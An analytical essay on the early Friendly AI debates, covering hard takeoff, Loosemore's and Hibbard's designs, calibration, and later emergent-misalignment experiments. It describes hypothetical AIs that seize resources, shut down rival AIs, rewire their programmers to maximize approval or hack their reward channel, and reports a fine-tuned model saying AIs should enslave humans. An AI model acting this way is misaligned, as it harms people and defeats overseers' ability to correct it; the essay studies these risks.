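# How confident predictions about Friendly AI were justified in the early AGI debates

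## The early debates and what was being predicted

Friendly AI is the early name for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals are reliably good for humanity, and for the work of designing one. An AGI is a machine that can learn and reason across the range of tasks that people can. Nobody had built one when the argument over Friendly AI started, around 2000, or by 2014, when its early phase was ending. The people arguing still made predictions about such machines, sometimes very confidently. A few held that a particular design was almost certain to be benevolent. Others were about as sure that an AGI built without the right precautions would kill everyone. Whether either side had grounds for so much confidence is a separate question from which side was right.

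### The lists, the institute and the people

The argument began on mailing lists. One was the Extropians list, which dated from the 1990s and was where transhumanists met, people who hoped technology would carry humanity past its biological limits. In September 2000 its members were discussing why an AI would want to be friendly. Lorrey (2000) answered that a superintelligence would see that it owed its existence to its makers, would learn market principles, and would help people to earn processing power and autonomy. He added that oversight systems would put down any superintelligences that were psychopathic. The man he was answering saw no reason to expect gratitude from an engineered mind, and proposed to approach it "with fear and trembling".

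Much of the Friendly AI debate took place on a second mailing list, SL4, and some on two others, AGI and Singularity. The lists shared many members. An October 2000 message to the Extropians list passed on an SL4 exchange about runaway AI from the night before, and in June 2006 someone sent the same reply about AI risk to four lists. The debate spread in 2006 to the blog Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson was a principal writer, and in 2009 to its offshoot, the community site LessWrong.

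The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), created in July 2000 and known since 2013 as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was at the center of the early debates. Its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of its early theory. He was optimistic at first. In *The Plan to Singularity*, most of which predates the institute, he gave 2010 as the target date for AI and thought 2005 would be better. By the end of 2004, he counted his former belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences among his mistakes (Yudkowsky 2004).

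Yudkowsky's most persistent opponent was Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI, first at Webmind and then at Novamente, whose system had the same name. Goertzel expected to learn how to make an AI moral largely by raising a young one. He still warmly endorsed Yudkowsky's first long treatment of the subject. According to LessWrong's *Ben Goertzel*, he held the title of Director of Research at SIAI in 2008, while SIAI and Novamente were jointly funding his project OpenCog. He disagreed with SIAI about the need for Friendly AI throughout.

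Three other people come up repeatedly. Richard Loosemore, who had long experience building AI systems, defended a kind of motivational design that he believed would be extremely stable. Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2001 to hard-wire superintelligent machines to recognize and value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky (2006) singled out this idea for criticism because Hibbard had been willing to publish it. Holden Karnofsky joined later as an outsider from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people had repeatedly asked to assess SIAI. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (Karnofsky 2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend SIAI.

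### Why the first attempt might be the last

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers every system past that point, no matter how advanced. A designer therefore cannot rely on the AI being too limited to cause harm, or on it believing something false, because such a method could work well for a while and then fail completely once the system outgrew it.

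A system would outgrow its safeguards through self-improvement. A seed AI, a term that LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits to Yudkowsky, is an AGI built to improve its own design repeatedly. A programmer writes the first version, which is good enough at programming to write a slightly better one, which is in turn better at writing the next. With more hardware, and transistors that switch much faster than neurons fire, the system might go from roughly human ability to far above it quickly by human standards. The debaters called a very fast rise a hard takeoff.

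If that picture is right, there is little chance to correct a mistake. People would live under whatever goals the system had when they lost the ability to change it, if they survived. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who knew SIAI's staff and wanted more groups like it, told Karnofsky this by phone in May 2011. In the edited transcript, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he calls hard takeoffs "one-way transitions that we can't course-correct nor reverse". Success might be final too, because Yudkowsky's stated aim before SIAI existed was at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and such a mind could presumably stop a later, worse one from being released.

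Not everyone accepted the premise. In October 2000 Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel was thinking of an AI that would gain intelligence slowly and keep operating inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to change his mind, or at least to get him to agree that it made sense to overdesign for the fast case. Hanson (2008), in *Fund UberTool?*, compared the idea to a company whose tools all improve one another, and noted that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Karnofsky granted that a powerful system might appear overnight but doubted that it had to act on its own. He pictured something like Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, since anyone could connect it to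 a trivial program that carried out its answers.

Much of the disagreement about confidence depends on how quickly people expect AI to grow. Someone who expects a hard takeoff needs the first version to be right, and so will demand far stronger evidence for the same claim about the same design than someone who expects slow growth, who can be relaxed about an error in the first version because there will be a second.

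### Four predictions that ran together

In the early AGI debates, people used "Will it be friendly?" to ask at least four different questions, and evidence that helps answer one often doesn't help answer another.

One question is whether a design will be friendly if somebody builds it exactly as specified. At the end of April 2001, John Marlow raised a scenario on the Extropians list that Yudkowsky recognized as a "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". Someone asks an AI to settle a famous open problem in mathematics, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so, killing everyone. The subgoal of getting more computing power overrides the goal it was supposed to serve. Yudkowsky replied, in a passage Marlow (2001) quoted back to the list, that this is "not a plausible failure of Friendliness" for the class of architectures he had described. His claim is about the design, so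 it could be true even if nobody ever managed to build it.

Goertzel treated whether a friendly system would stay friendly as it changed itself as a separate question in a message to Yudkowsky of 28 January 2001, which he posted in his *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*. He strongly suspected that the first AIs able to replicate without human help would be friendly enough to want friendly offspring, but doubted that this would still hold by "the 99'th generation after that". He expected indifference rather than malice. AIs would find other AIs more interesting than people, much as people find one another more interesting than animals, and friendliness to humans would fall to, say, number 5,347 on their list of priorities. He also drew on his experiments with genetic algorithms, programs that search for solutions by copying, mutating and selecting candidates. The starting point hardly mattered in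 those experiments, because the population ended up in whichever stable condition was easiest to reach. By this argument, if indifference to humans is easier to reach than friendliness, AIs will eventually become indifferent, however friendly the first generation was.

Yudkowsky had objected that evolution requires imperfect copying, and that a Friendly AI would have no reason to allow changes to the friendliness of its copies. Goertzel replied that an AI unsure about a change to itself might sensibly test it on a clone first, and would then be choosing to copy itself imperfectly. Neither man had a system to test this on. The genetic algorithm experiments were on populations under selection, and the two men disagreed about whether a self-modifying AI resembles such a population.

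The distinction between these two predictions matters even to someone who hopes to settle the question by proof. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) proposed defining Friendliness as an invariant, a property that a self-improving system provably keeps through all its changes. He noted that this leaves open whether the property is the right one. A system that provably goes on maximizing its "reward channel" might redefine the channel as an internal counter and increment it forever. The theorem would still hold, but Yudkowsky wrote that "you would have proved something unhelpful".

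A third prediction concerns whether a particular team will succeed. The relevant facts are about money, staff and competence, and they don't bear on whether a Friendly AI is possible. In December 2004 Goertzel (2004) complained on SL4 that funding Novamente's AGI work through consulting was "*massively* too sluggish". Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011 that he was struggling for a way to evaluate the SIAI team and did not see the technical accomplishments he would expect of people with such aims. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that he opened a meeting with MIRI's leaders by admitting that he often heard himself call their strategy bad without really knowing what they were doing or why.

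The last and loosest of the four predictions is that the world will turn out well. This depends on more than whether a given design is sound. The makers of a hopeless design may never finish it, and even if somebody has a sound design, somebody else may switch on an unsound one first. Hibbard made a similar point in 2003. His critique of SIAI, preserved in Yudkowsky's reply (2003), begins by complaining that the institute had failed to recognize the importance of the political process in creating safe AI.

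The four probabilities can differ widely, so a person can be quite sure of a design without having predicted much about the future. Suppose, using invented figures, that a design has a 90% chance of being friendly as built and a 90% chance of staying friendly if it starts that way, and that the team holding it has a 5% chance of getting there first. The chance that this team delivers a lasting Friendly AI is then about 4%. The world's overall chances also depend on the 95% of cases in which this team isn't first. They are about 99% if all those cases go well, and about 4% if they all go badly.

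### Credence, frequency and calibration

Most of the numbers in the debate are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. They differ from frequencies, which are counted. If it rained on 30 of the last 100 October days in some town, 30% is a frequency. When a forecaster looks at the pressure charts and gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, that is a credence, since tomorrow happens only once and will be either wet or dry.

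Checking a forecaster's probabilities takes a long run of forecasts, because one day's weather can't show whether a 70% chance of rain was right. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the predictions come true. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on.

In *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky asked for a model that is both calibrated and sharp, one that puts essentially all of its probability on friendly outcomes and is justified in doing so. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of October days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every October morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

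No AGIs existed, so there were no past cases from which to estimate probabilities. Nobody could check a forecaster's calibration directly either. If a hard takeoff happens at most once, either outcome is compatible with both a 10% and a 90% forecast, and if it causes extinction, nobody will be left to check. People could judge a forecast only by the reasons behind it or by the forecaster's record on other questions.

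### The stated estimates

The estimates below date from 2001 to 2011. They do not cover the full range of the debate, from "one in a billion" to 99.99%, but they show that people were seldom estimating the same thing.

| Date | Who | What he claimed | Condition or time limit | Prediction concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2001 | Goertzel | Friendliness likely in the first self-replicating AIs, doubtful by the "99'th generation" | No date | Stays friendly |
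| About 30 April 2001 | Yudkowsky, quoted by Marlow | A subgoal overriding the main goal is "not a plausible failure" | An AI of the architecture he described | Friendly as built |
| January 2005 | Yudkowsky, on Novamente | "we all die" | Completion of Novamente (implied); no date | Friendly as built, extended to the world |
| 2011 | Yudkowsky, to Greg Egan | Odds of badly done AI wiping us out "easily larger than 10%" | No date | The world turns out well |
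| 10 May 2011 | Tallinn, in Karnofsky and Tallinn | Probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits | No date | The world turns out well |

"We all die" can only have been a conditional prediction. It would be the most extreme entry if it were unconditional, but it makes sense as a claim about what would follow if Goertzel finished Novamente and it worked. The system was then too undeveloped to kill anyone. Two months later, Goertzel (2005) wrote that its module for probabilistic inference existed only as a prototype, which handled a number of simple test problems in commonsense reasoning pretty well, provided that the knowledge reached it in a reasonably simple format. Someone could therefore make the prediction and still think that Goertzel would never succeed. The general reasoning behind such a prediction is easiest to find in the words of an opponent. In *The Singularity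 Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) complained that one had to construct the argument oneself, and reconstructed it like this: an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture will probably have a hard takeoff, and the result will probably be a mind of the common sort that does not keep humans happy or keep them around. He thought this reasoning was sound but rejected its premises.

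Yudkowsky's 10% comes from a blog discussion with the novelist Greg Egan, six years after the verdict on Novamente. The 10% is milder than the certainty of that verdict, but he could have held both views at once. The verdict assumes that one particular system gets built, while the 10% also covers futures in which nobody builds a dangerous AGI or somebody builds a safe one. Readers noticed at the time that the 10% had no date attached, which makes it hard to compare with other predictions. One of them offered to bet against it at 1000 to 1, which was safe to offer because nobody could have collected.

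In the same call, Tallinn used the phrase "double digits" first for the probability of dying in an AGI disaster, with no time limit, and then for the probability of a hard takeoff this century. The phrase could mean anything from 10% to 99%. The wording is not quite verbatim, since the document is a paraphrase that both men edited afterwards.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call, and he questioned the concepts themselves rather than offering a lower number. He said that "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" were so vague that the leading possibility in his mind was that "these concepts just won't apply at all to what actually happens". Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what they expected, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be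 the ones most likely to set it off.

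## Confidence from the structure of the design

The way an AGI's parts fit together could justify confidence in it. An engineer can say that a suspension bridge will survive the loss of one hanger without cutting one, because the neighboring hangers will take up the load. Richard Loosemore argued about AGI in this way for roughly ten years and became much more confident over that time, although he never had a finished system to examine.

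### From a slight inclination to a saint

In August 2005 Loosemore was still cautious. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, 2005), he asked the members of SL4 to imagine a new seed AI whose makers have given it curiosity as its only motive. It reads about motivation systems, looks at its own blueprint, and realizes that its pleasure in learning comes from a module. It could build other modules and come to enjoy anything, including turning everything into paperclips, so it has to decide what it would like to enjoy.

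He thought that the available motives were either convergent or divergent, by analogy with infinite series. Divergent motives, such as a taste for murder or a complete lack of moral limits, could eventually lead the AI to wipe out all sentient beings. Compassion is convergent because it limits what the AI will try next. An AI that understood itself would also know that earlier sentient beings had produced its thoughts and feelings, and he expected it to side with them. He didn't claim that it had to, but wrote that with no criteria either way, it would be "slightly inclined" to make the convergent choice.

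That is a weak basis for confidence, because by his own account the choice would happen only once. He expected a compassionate first AI to shut down its rivals until it could redesign their motives, and he called the moment of choice the hinge point in the history of the solar system. If "slightly inclined" meant, say, a 60% chance, the other 40% would cover the futures in which the AI adopts a motive that could end all sentient life.

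Brian Atkins had objected on the list that an AI that wants only paperclips has no motive to want anything else, however well it understands itself. Loosemore answered that he sometimes lost patience with his son, shouted, and regretted it, and that he would have switched off his anger permanently if he could. He thought this wish came from self-knowledge alone, since he had not gained a new motive to produce it. But a father who regrets shouting at his son presumably loves him, and that love is a motive he already had. A machine with only curiosity has no comparable motive.

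If self-knowledge can override motives, then the motives an AI ends up with are, as Loosemore put it, "quite probably not determined" by those it starts with. He still believed something like this a few years later, in an exchange about AI researcher Steve Omohundro's claim that AIs will want to preserve their goals. He said he might be willing to rewire one of his own preferences as an experiment, even though he had no present desire for the change, because he knew he would be happy with it afterwards.

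By February 2011 Loosemore had nearly reversed this position. On the Extropians list, Kelly Anderson quoted a claim from his website that human-like motivation "can be engineered to be extremely stable", and asked whether he was implying that humans are safe. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, Loosemore (2011) replied that humans by themselves are certainly not safe, but that an AGI with the same kind of motivation mechanism could be.

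He described thinking as the work of a swarm of simple agents, each adjusting itself to its neighbors, in a process called weak constraint relaxation. A constraint is a preference about how two things should fit together, and it is weak because other constraints can outweigh it. When someone looks at a room, signals from the eye fix the states of some agents, and the rest shift until they settle into an interpretation that satisfies most of the constraints. Motives work the same way, through a diffuse collection of agents that push the system to want certain things. A bizarre new motive would break many constraints at once, so the system keeps settling back toward a "large global attractor", a state it returns to from a wide range of starting points.

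Evolution gave humans selfish and aggressive modules as well as empathic ones. Loosemore proposed building an AGI without the selfish and aggressive ones, and expected the result to be "an altruistic saint of an AGI". He argued that if it started out wanting to help humans, it could develop only ideas consistent with that, and if it redesigned itself, it would keep its motives consistent with the original ones. He thought random damage was about as likely to make it violent as a cosmic ray was to give someone a working third arm.

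The 2005 view and the 2011 view are hard to reconcile. In 2005 he expected even an AI with violent motives to learn about them and realize that it could switch them off. If an AI can switch off violent motives once it understands them, nothing in the structure stops it from switching off kind ones too. He could answer that understanding only ever leads toward compassion, but then the safety would depend on what a clever mind concludes rather than on the constraints.

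Michael Wilson, replying to Loosemore on SL4 in October 2005, explained that others on the list had been asking for a perfect likeness to humans because any safety advantage would disappear if the likeness was imperfect. Loosemore's saint is deliberately an imperfect likeness, because he removes the modules for selfishness and aggression. Few if any humans lack these traits entirely, so there was no case to show how the remaining modules would behave on their own. Loosemore had proposed to study such questions by putting different motivation systems into small artificial minds and watching them interact in simple virtual worlds. Wilson found the idea reasonable as research but "ridiculously unsafe", and thought that it did not help solve the hard problem of designing a stable and friendly system.

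### A thousand constraints

Spreading motivation over many constraints does protect against some faults, and a rough calculation shows how much. The figures are illustrative and do not come from Loosemore. Suppose a motivation system has 1,000 constraints, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, and goes wrong only if at least 500 fail. On average, 100 will fail.

The Chernoff bound gives an upper limit on the chance of 500 or more failures. It uses a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 9 for each constraint that fails.

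1. Each constraint multiplies the score by 9 with probability 0.1 and leaves it alone with probability 0.9. The average factor is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.
2. Because the constraints fail independently, the average factors multiply. The average score for the whole system is 1.8¹⁰⁰⁰.
3. If 500 or more constraints fail, the score is at least 9⁵⁰⁰, which equals 3¹⁰⁰⁰.
4. A quantity that is never negative can't reach a given level more often than its average divided by that level. (If more than a tenth of households had a million dollars, average wealth would be more than $100,000.) So the chance of 500 or more failures is at most 1.8¹⁰⁰⁰ / 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.6¹⁰⁰⁰.
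5. That comes to about 1.4 × 10⁻²²², which is below 10⁻²²¹.

Any multiplier above 1 would give a valid ceiling, and 9 gives the lowest one.

When Loosemore later defended his view, he openly relied on the constraints failing independently. A critic suggested that an AI might weigh its constraints wrongly, and he replied that most of them, probably thousands, would have to fail simultaneously and independently. If the failures are independent, he is right, because so many at once would be extremely improbable.

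A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats many safeguards at once. For example, three backup generators in the same basement can all fail in one flood. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single fault disables at least half the constraints. The total chance of failure is then 0.01 + 0.99 × (1.4 × 10⁻²²²), which is effectively 1%. Using a million constraints instead of a thousand would still leave it at 1%.

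If the constraints all come out of one training process, a flaw in that process may affect every one of them. If one team decides what counts as empathy, they may all embody the same mistaken idea. The constraints in Loosemore's design also reinforce one another, so 900 sound ones could correct 100 faulty ones, but a faulty majority could distort the sound ones by the same mechanism.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for cosmic rays, which makes Loosemore's claim about random damage quite plausible. It is a much worse assumption for self-redesign, because one process, with one set of errors, may rewrite all the constraints. In the exchange about Omohundro, a correspondent pointed out that Loosemore's design had no mechanism for improving the system as a whole. The correspondent thought that a seed AI would need such a mechanism, and that it might be a single point of failure for Friendliness.

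Anyone who wants to be 99.99% sure of a design like this has to show that the chance of a common-cause failure is below 1 in 10,000, and counting constraints doesn't help show that.

### Stable in the wrong place

Loosemore argued in 2011 that a friendly AGI would stay friendly through learning and redesign, but he assumed that it would be friendly when built. Stability doesn't justify that assumption, because a motivation system can be stable and still have the wrong motives, just as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl wherever someone has put the bowl.

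Suppose a team tries to build empathy into a machine but instead builds a strong aversion to signs of distress. While the machine is weak, the two look alike, since comforting people reduces the signs of distress. Once it is powerful, it could reduce those signs further by sedating everyone. Stability then makes things worse, because the machine returns to its aversion whenever somebody tries to correct it and preserves the aversion when it redesigns itself.

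This problem came up when Loosemore presented his views on LessWrong in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. A reader asked him how likely an AI was to be a psychopath. Loosemore answered instead about an AI designed to have empathy, and put the probability close to 1, provided its makers understood empathy and could build it. (Taken literally, this means that the AI would almost certainly be a psychopath, but he clearly meant the opposite.) Hardly anyone who granted this condition would dispute the number. Yudkowsky and his colleagues were worried because they thought nobody knew how to meet the condition.

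### The maverick nanny

The essay discussed on LessWrong was a later version of a symposium paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014). Loosemore attacked scenarios in which people try to make an AI friendly and it harms them by following its goals too literally. In one, described by Gary Marcus in the *New Yorker*, a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In another, from a MIRI document, a superintelligence rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

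Loosemore argued that a superintelligent machine would have to know that its concepts have vague edges, that new information can overturn its beliefs, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it often has to cut a search short for lack of resources. In the scenario, the machine concludes that everyone should be put on a dopamine drip, and its programmers tell it that the plan is the result of a design error. The scenario works only if the machine carries on anyway, treating its conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they are not. Loosemore called this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

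He did not think that a machine could habitually ignore overwhelming evidence and also be dangerous. Such a machine, he thought, would probably have ignored evidence throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent. In the symposium version, he concluded that a machine with this contradiction in its design would most likely notice it and modify itself "to make itself safe". On LessWrong, this became "less unstable, and (probably) safer".

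Richard Loosemore blamed the disaster scenarios on one type of design, which he called Canonical Logical AI, in which a machine has explicit goal statements and chooses whatever it expects to score highest against them. His alternative was swarm relaxation, in which both motives and beliefs emerge from large numbers of weak constraints. He counted no working general intelligences of the first type and about seven billion of the second, all of them humans. Humans are good evidence that minds of the second type can be intelligent, but poor evidence that such minds are safe, since he had said himself that humans are not.

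### Understanding and caring

An early commenter on Loosemore's LessWrong version asked why discovering a mistake would change the machine's goal. In the commenter's example, the programmers try to write down benevolence but instead write down some other quantity, called B001. The machine may realize that humans mean something else by "benevolence", but it would still maximize B001 because that is what it is programmed to do.

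The charge of incoherence has a gap. A machine that knows it is fallible should doubt whether the drip will maximize B001, and should check. But if the drip does maximize B001, the machine has made no mistake in its planning, and it need not have any false beliefs about what its makers wanted, because the mistake was made by them. Similarly, many people know that sexual desire exists because it led their ancestors to have children, and they use contraception without any sense of contradiction.

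The order of events adds to the difficulty, because the makers of a superintelligence have to write its goals while it is still immature and their own understanding of human values is incomplete. Once mature, it might work out exactly what they wanted. But even if they told it to become friendly once it was clever enough, they would have to put that instruction into a form that the early machine would follow, and an error in that form would continue to affect what the later machine does.

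Loosemore replied that the commenter was assuming what he needed to prove. By "benevolence" Loosemore had meant the ordinary human idea, and his essay was about the mismatch between that idea and the code. His swarm relaxation design suggests a better answer. The objection seems to apply only to a machine whose goals are kept separate from its knowledge, so that it can learn what people want without any effect on its goals. In a swarm relaxation system, the same process handles both, and everything the machine knows about people's wishes can affect what it decides to do. A defender of Loosemore's view compared a separate goal system to a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a button. People could build one, but it would take extra effort and they would have no reason to.

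This argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that every AGI must be literal-minded, but an integrated machine isn't necessarily benevolent. Con artists use the same brain to understand what their victims want and to deceive them. An integrated system will be friendly only if its knowledge of what people want leads it to give them that, which depends on how its developers built or trained it.

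Loosemore also pointed to an obvious safeguard, code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea", but warned that an AI told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it wouldn't first ask whether they minded. That depends on whether the programmers tell it to get approval before acting, which would forbid rewiring them without asking, or to get as much approval as possible, which rewiring them would achieve. The same people write the check and the goals, so one misunderstanding could make both wrong.

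### Evidence from language models

A language model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers then train it further to be a helpful assistant. Loosemore had a different system in mind, but a language model is closer to swarm relaxation than to a planner with written goals, because its knowledge and conduct both come from the same billions of numerical connections and its developers do not write its goals into a separate module.

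In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued, in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, that models like OpenAI's GPT-4 should change some minds. He read MIRI's older work as predicting that people would find it hard to give a machine a usable specification of human values. By then GPT-4 could judge ordinary moral cases about as well as most people, and anyone could ask it whether some outcome was good. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting them into the AI's preferences rather than its predictions. Barnett had anticipated this reply and agreed that understanding values is not the same as caring about them. He claimed that a model whose moral judgments people can consult and build on is worth more than an understanding they can't access, inside a machine nobody can direct.

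Barnett's evidence counts against the confident prediction that a machine told to make people happy would put them on a dopamine drip because it misunderstood the instruction. It gives much less support to near-certainty of success, because a model that judges ordinary cases well may judge badly when a far more capable system is searching for plans the model will approve.

Experiments on preferences and conduct, the other side of Yudkowsky's distinction, have been less reassuring. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model already trained to behave well, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the retrained model gave misaligned answers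 about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, the wider change did not appear. The implied intention behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself. *Nature* published a revised version of the study in January 2026.

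Two follow-up papers in 2025 investigated the cause. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in much smaller models, and could do so with an extremely simple change to a single layer. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers found an internal pattern associated with morally dubious characters that strongly influenced whether a model behaved this way. They also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behavior.

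This looks a lot like a common-cause failure. The model behaved well across an enormous range of subjects, but this good conduct didn't rest on independent safeguards, because one narrow change shifted much of it at once. The change probably didn't remove the model's knowledge of what people value, since the new examples were all about code. The model's conduct stopped matching its knowledge even though it had no separate goal module, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that integration alone will keep the two consistent.

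Loosemore could fairly reply that the researchers altered the model from outside, so the experiment doesn't show that a system will drift when left to redesign itself. The model's quick recovery is also at least mildly encouraging. And a language model learns from human writing, including its villains, while he wanted to build a mind without the selfish and aggressive parts. Nobody has built that mind, so the experiments can't refute his claim about it, but he also had no observations of it to justify near certainty.

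## Confidence from training and tests

Loosemore could argue only from a design. To get evidence of how a machine behaves, people can teach it to behave well and then observe what it does. In the early debates, Bill Hibbard and Ben Goertzel both put their hopes in some form of teaching. The main difficulty is that people would teach and test a young, weak AGI but want to predict the behavior of an old, powerful one.

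### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

In 2001, Hibbard proposed building fairly simple machines that would learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. People would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as emotional values. The more intelligent machines would use reinforcement learning, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment. They would also learn to predict what would make people happy, as investors' programs learn to predict the prices of securities.

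In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted this proposal. He asked whether a network might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligence with these values might tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", a passage that Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, quoted in full. The chapter also told a story about a US Army neural network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It learned to detect cloudy days instead, because the photographers had taken all the tank pictures in cloudy weather. (The story may be a legend. The writer Gwern Branwen later looked for its source and found no good evidence that it happened.)

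Hibbard objected on 5 June that he had never proposed using neural networks like the army's, and that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and so would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces. He also said he had changed the design in a 2004 paper. Because the world would keep changing, especially once it contained intelligent machines, he now wanted the machine to keep learning to recognize people and their happiness. The reward for this learning would be the agreement of the people it recognized, and the reward for its behavior would be human happiness, as recognized in this way.

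Yudkowsky replied the next day that the tank story illustrated a general problem with learning from labeled examples, and that Hibbard's design did not avoid it. He argued that the network's mistake looks stupid only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted, and that even a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same photographs. Because "the AI *is* the code," he wrote, it would not look over its code and hand it back if the code did something its makers hadn't intended.

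He also argued that trainers can correct an AI only on cases that have already come up, which is the most important point in the exchange for anyone who wants to rely on tests. A young AI can't fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so its trainers have no chance to teach it that this doesn't count as happiness. Once it can, the vast number of smiley faces outweighs any frowns from its trainers.

On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he meant that reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, or that it could produce intelligence but not friendliness. Hibbard argued that the tank network was simply unintelligent, while the smiley-face machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to take over the galaxy yet absurdly bad at something any person can do. He withdrew the idea of hard-wired recognition, though he wasn't sure it would inevitably fail, and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger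 version.

Hibbard gave six conditions for a fair example. The machine would recognize people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and would keep relearning how to do so. It would count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy ones. It would combine people's happiness in some way, such as averaging, that gave it no reason simply to add or remove people, and it would give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness. It would also model what makes each person happy in the long run and how people affect one another. Hibbard wrote that if Yudkowsky's example worked only against a weaker version, it would show only that he needed the weaker version to make his argument.

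The request was fair, but the list is not very reassuring. It includes the rule about the dead because someone noticed that a machine maximizing happiness could do so by killing unhappy people. The rule closes that loophole but not the ones nobody has noticed. Yudkowsky dismissed the six conditions as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

In his longest answer, on 12 June, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a human face. Even a trivial program could do that by comparing pixels. But pictures don't come labelled "happy" or "not happy", and where to draw the line depends on what the person sorting them wants. A machine might see every difference between a smiley face and a human smile and still classify both as things to produce more of.

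In his example, an AI's training data contain three human smiles, labeled positive, and twelve other things (dogs, cats, boats and a car), labeled negative. The AI grows into a superintelligence and meets two new human smiles, three smiley faces, and some galaxies and nanofactories. One possible rule counts only human smiles as positive, and another also counts smiley faces. Both rules give the right answer on all fifteen training examples, so a perfect score gives no reason to think that the AI has learned the rule its makers intended.

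If the programmers in the tank story had wanted to detect cloudy days, they could have used the same photographs with the same labels, and a network that detected tanks would have learned the wrong distinction.

Hibbard's last message, of 15 June, had a reasonable reply to this. People constantly depend on agreeing about how to classify things, and almost all agree on what counts as a human. Hibbard argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn the human consensus if it was rewarded for classifying things as humans do. People would then supply the information that the pictures alone don't contain.

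But the machine then needs a rule for what counts as agreement, which it also has to learn from examples. Yudkowsky had already imagined the result, a universe full of tiny molecular speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard also pointed out in *Reply to AIRisk* that people can train even simple networks to tell tiny smiley faces from human ones. That works if somebody thinks to include smiley faces in the training data with the right label, but Yudkowsky was worried about the cases that nobody includes.

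Hibbard still held his position six years later. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he told Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director, that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed that it could learn them, but said that "capability does not imply motivation". The same gap between understanding and caring had troubled Loosemore's critics. Muehlhauser compared getting the first superintelligence to learn and maximize human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

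Hibbard's best argument in that dialogue was an analogy with language. Linguists had spent generations writing down rules, but programs based on those rules worked poorly. Programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real language did better, and he expected the same to be true of human values. He was right about language, and GPT-4's moral judgments suggest that machines can learn values this way too. Those judgments don't show what a machine will do with the knowledge, and Hibbard did not claim to have settled that question. He told Muehlhauser that they differed because they had different intuitions, and that he had no proof of a solution.

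### The algorithm nobody had named

Much of the 2006 exchange was about what an example can prove. Yudkowsky complained that a designer who hasn't specified an algorithm can answer any objection by saying that the real algorithm won't have that problem. He knew of just one proposal precise enough to prevent this reply, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. He wrote that if designers could assume an unspecified good implementation, he could claim that all Friendly AI needs is a computer program and call the choice of program an implementation issue.

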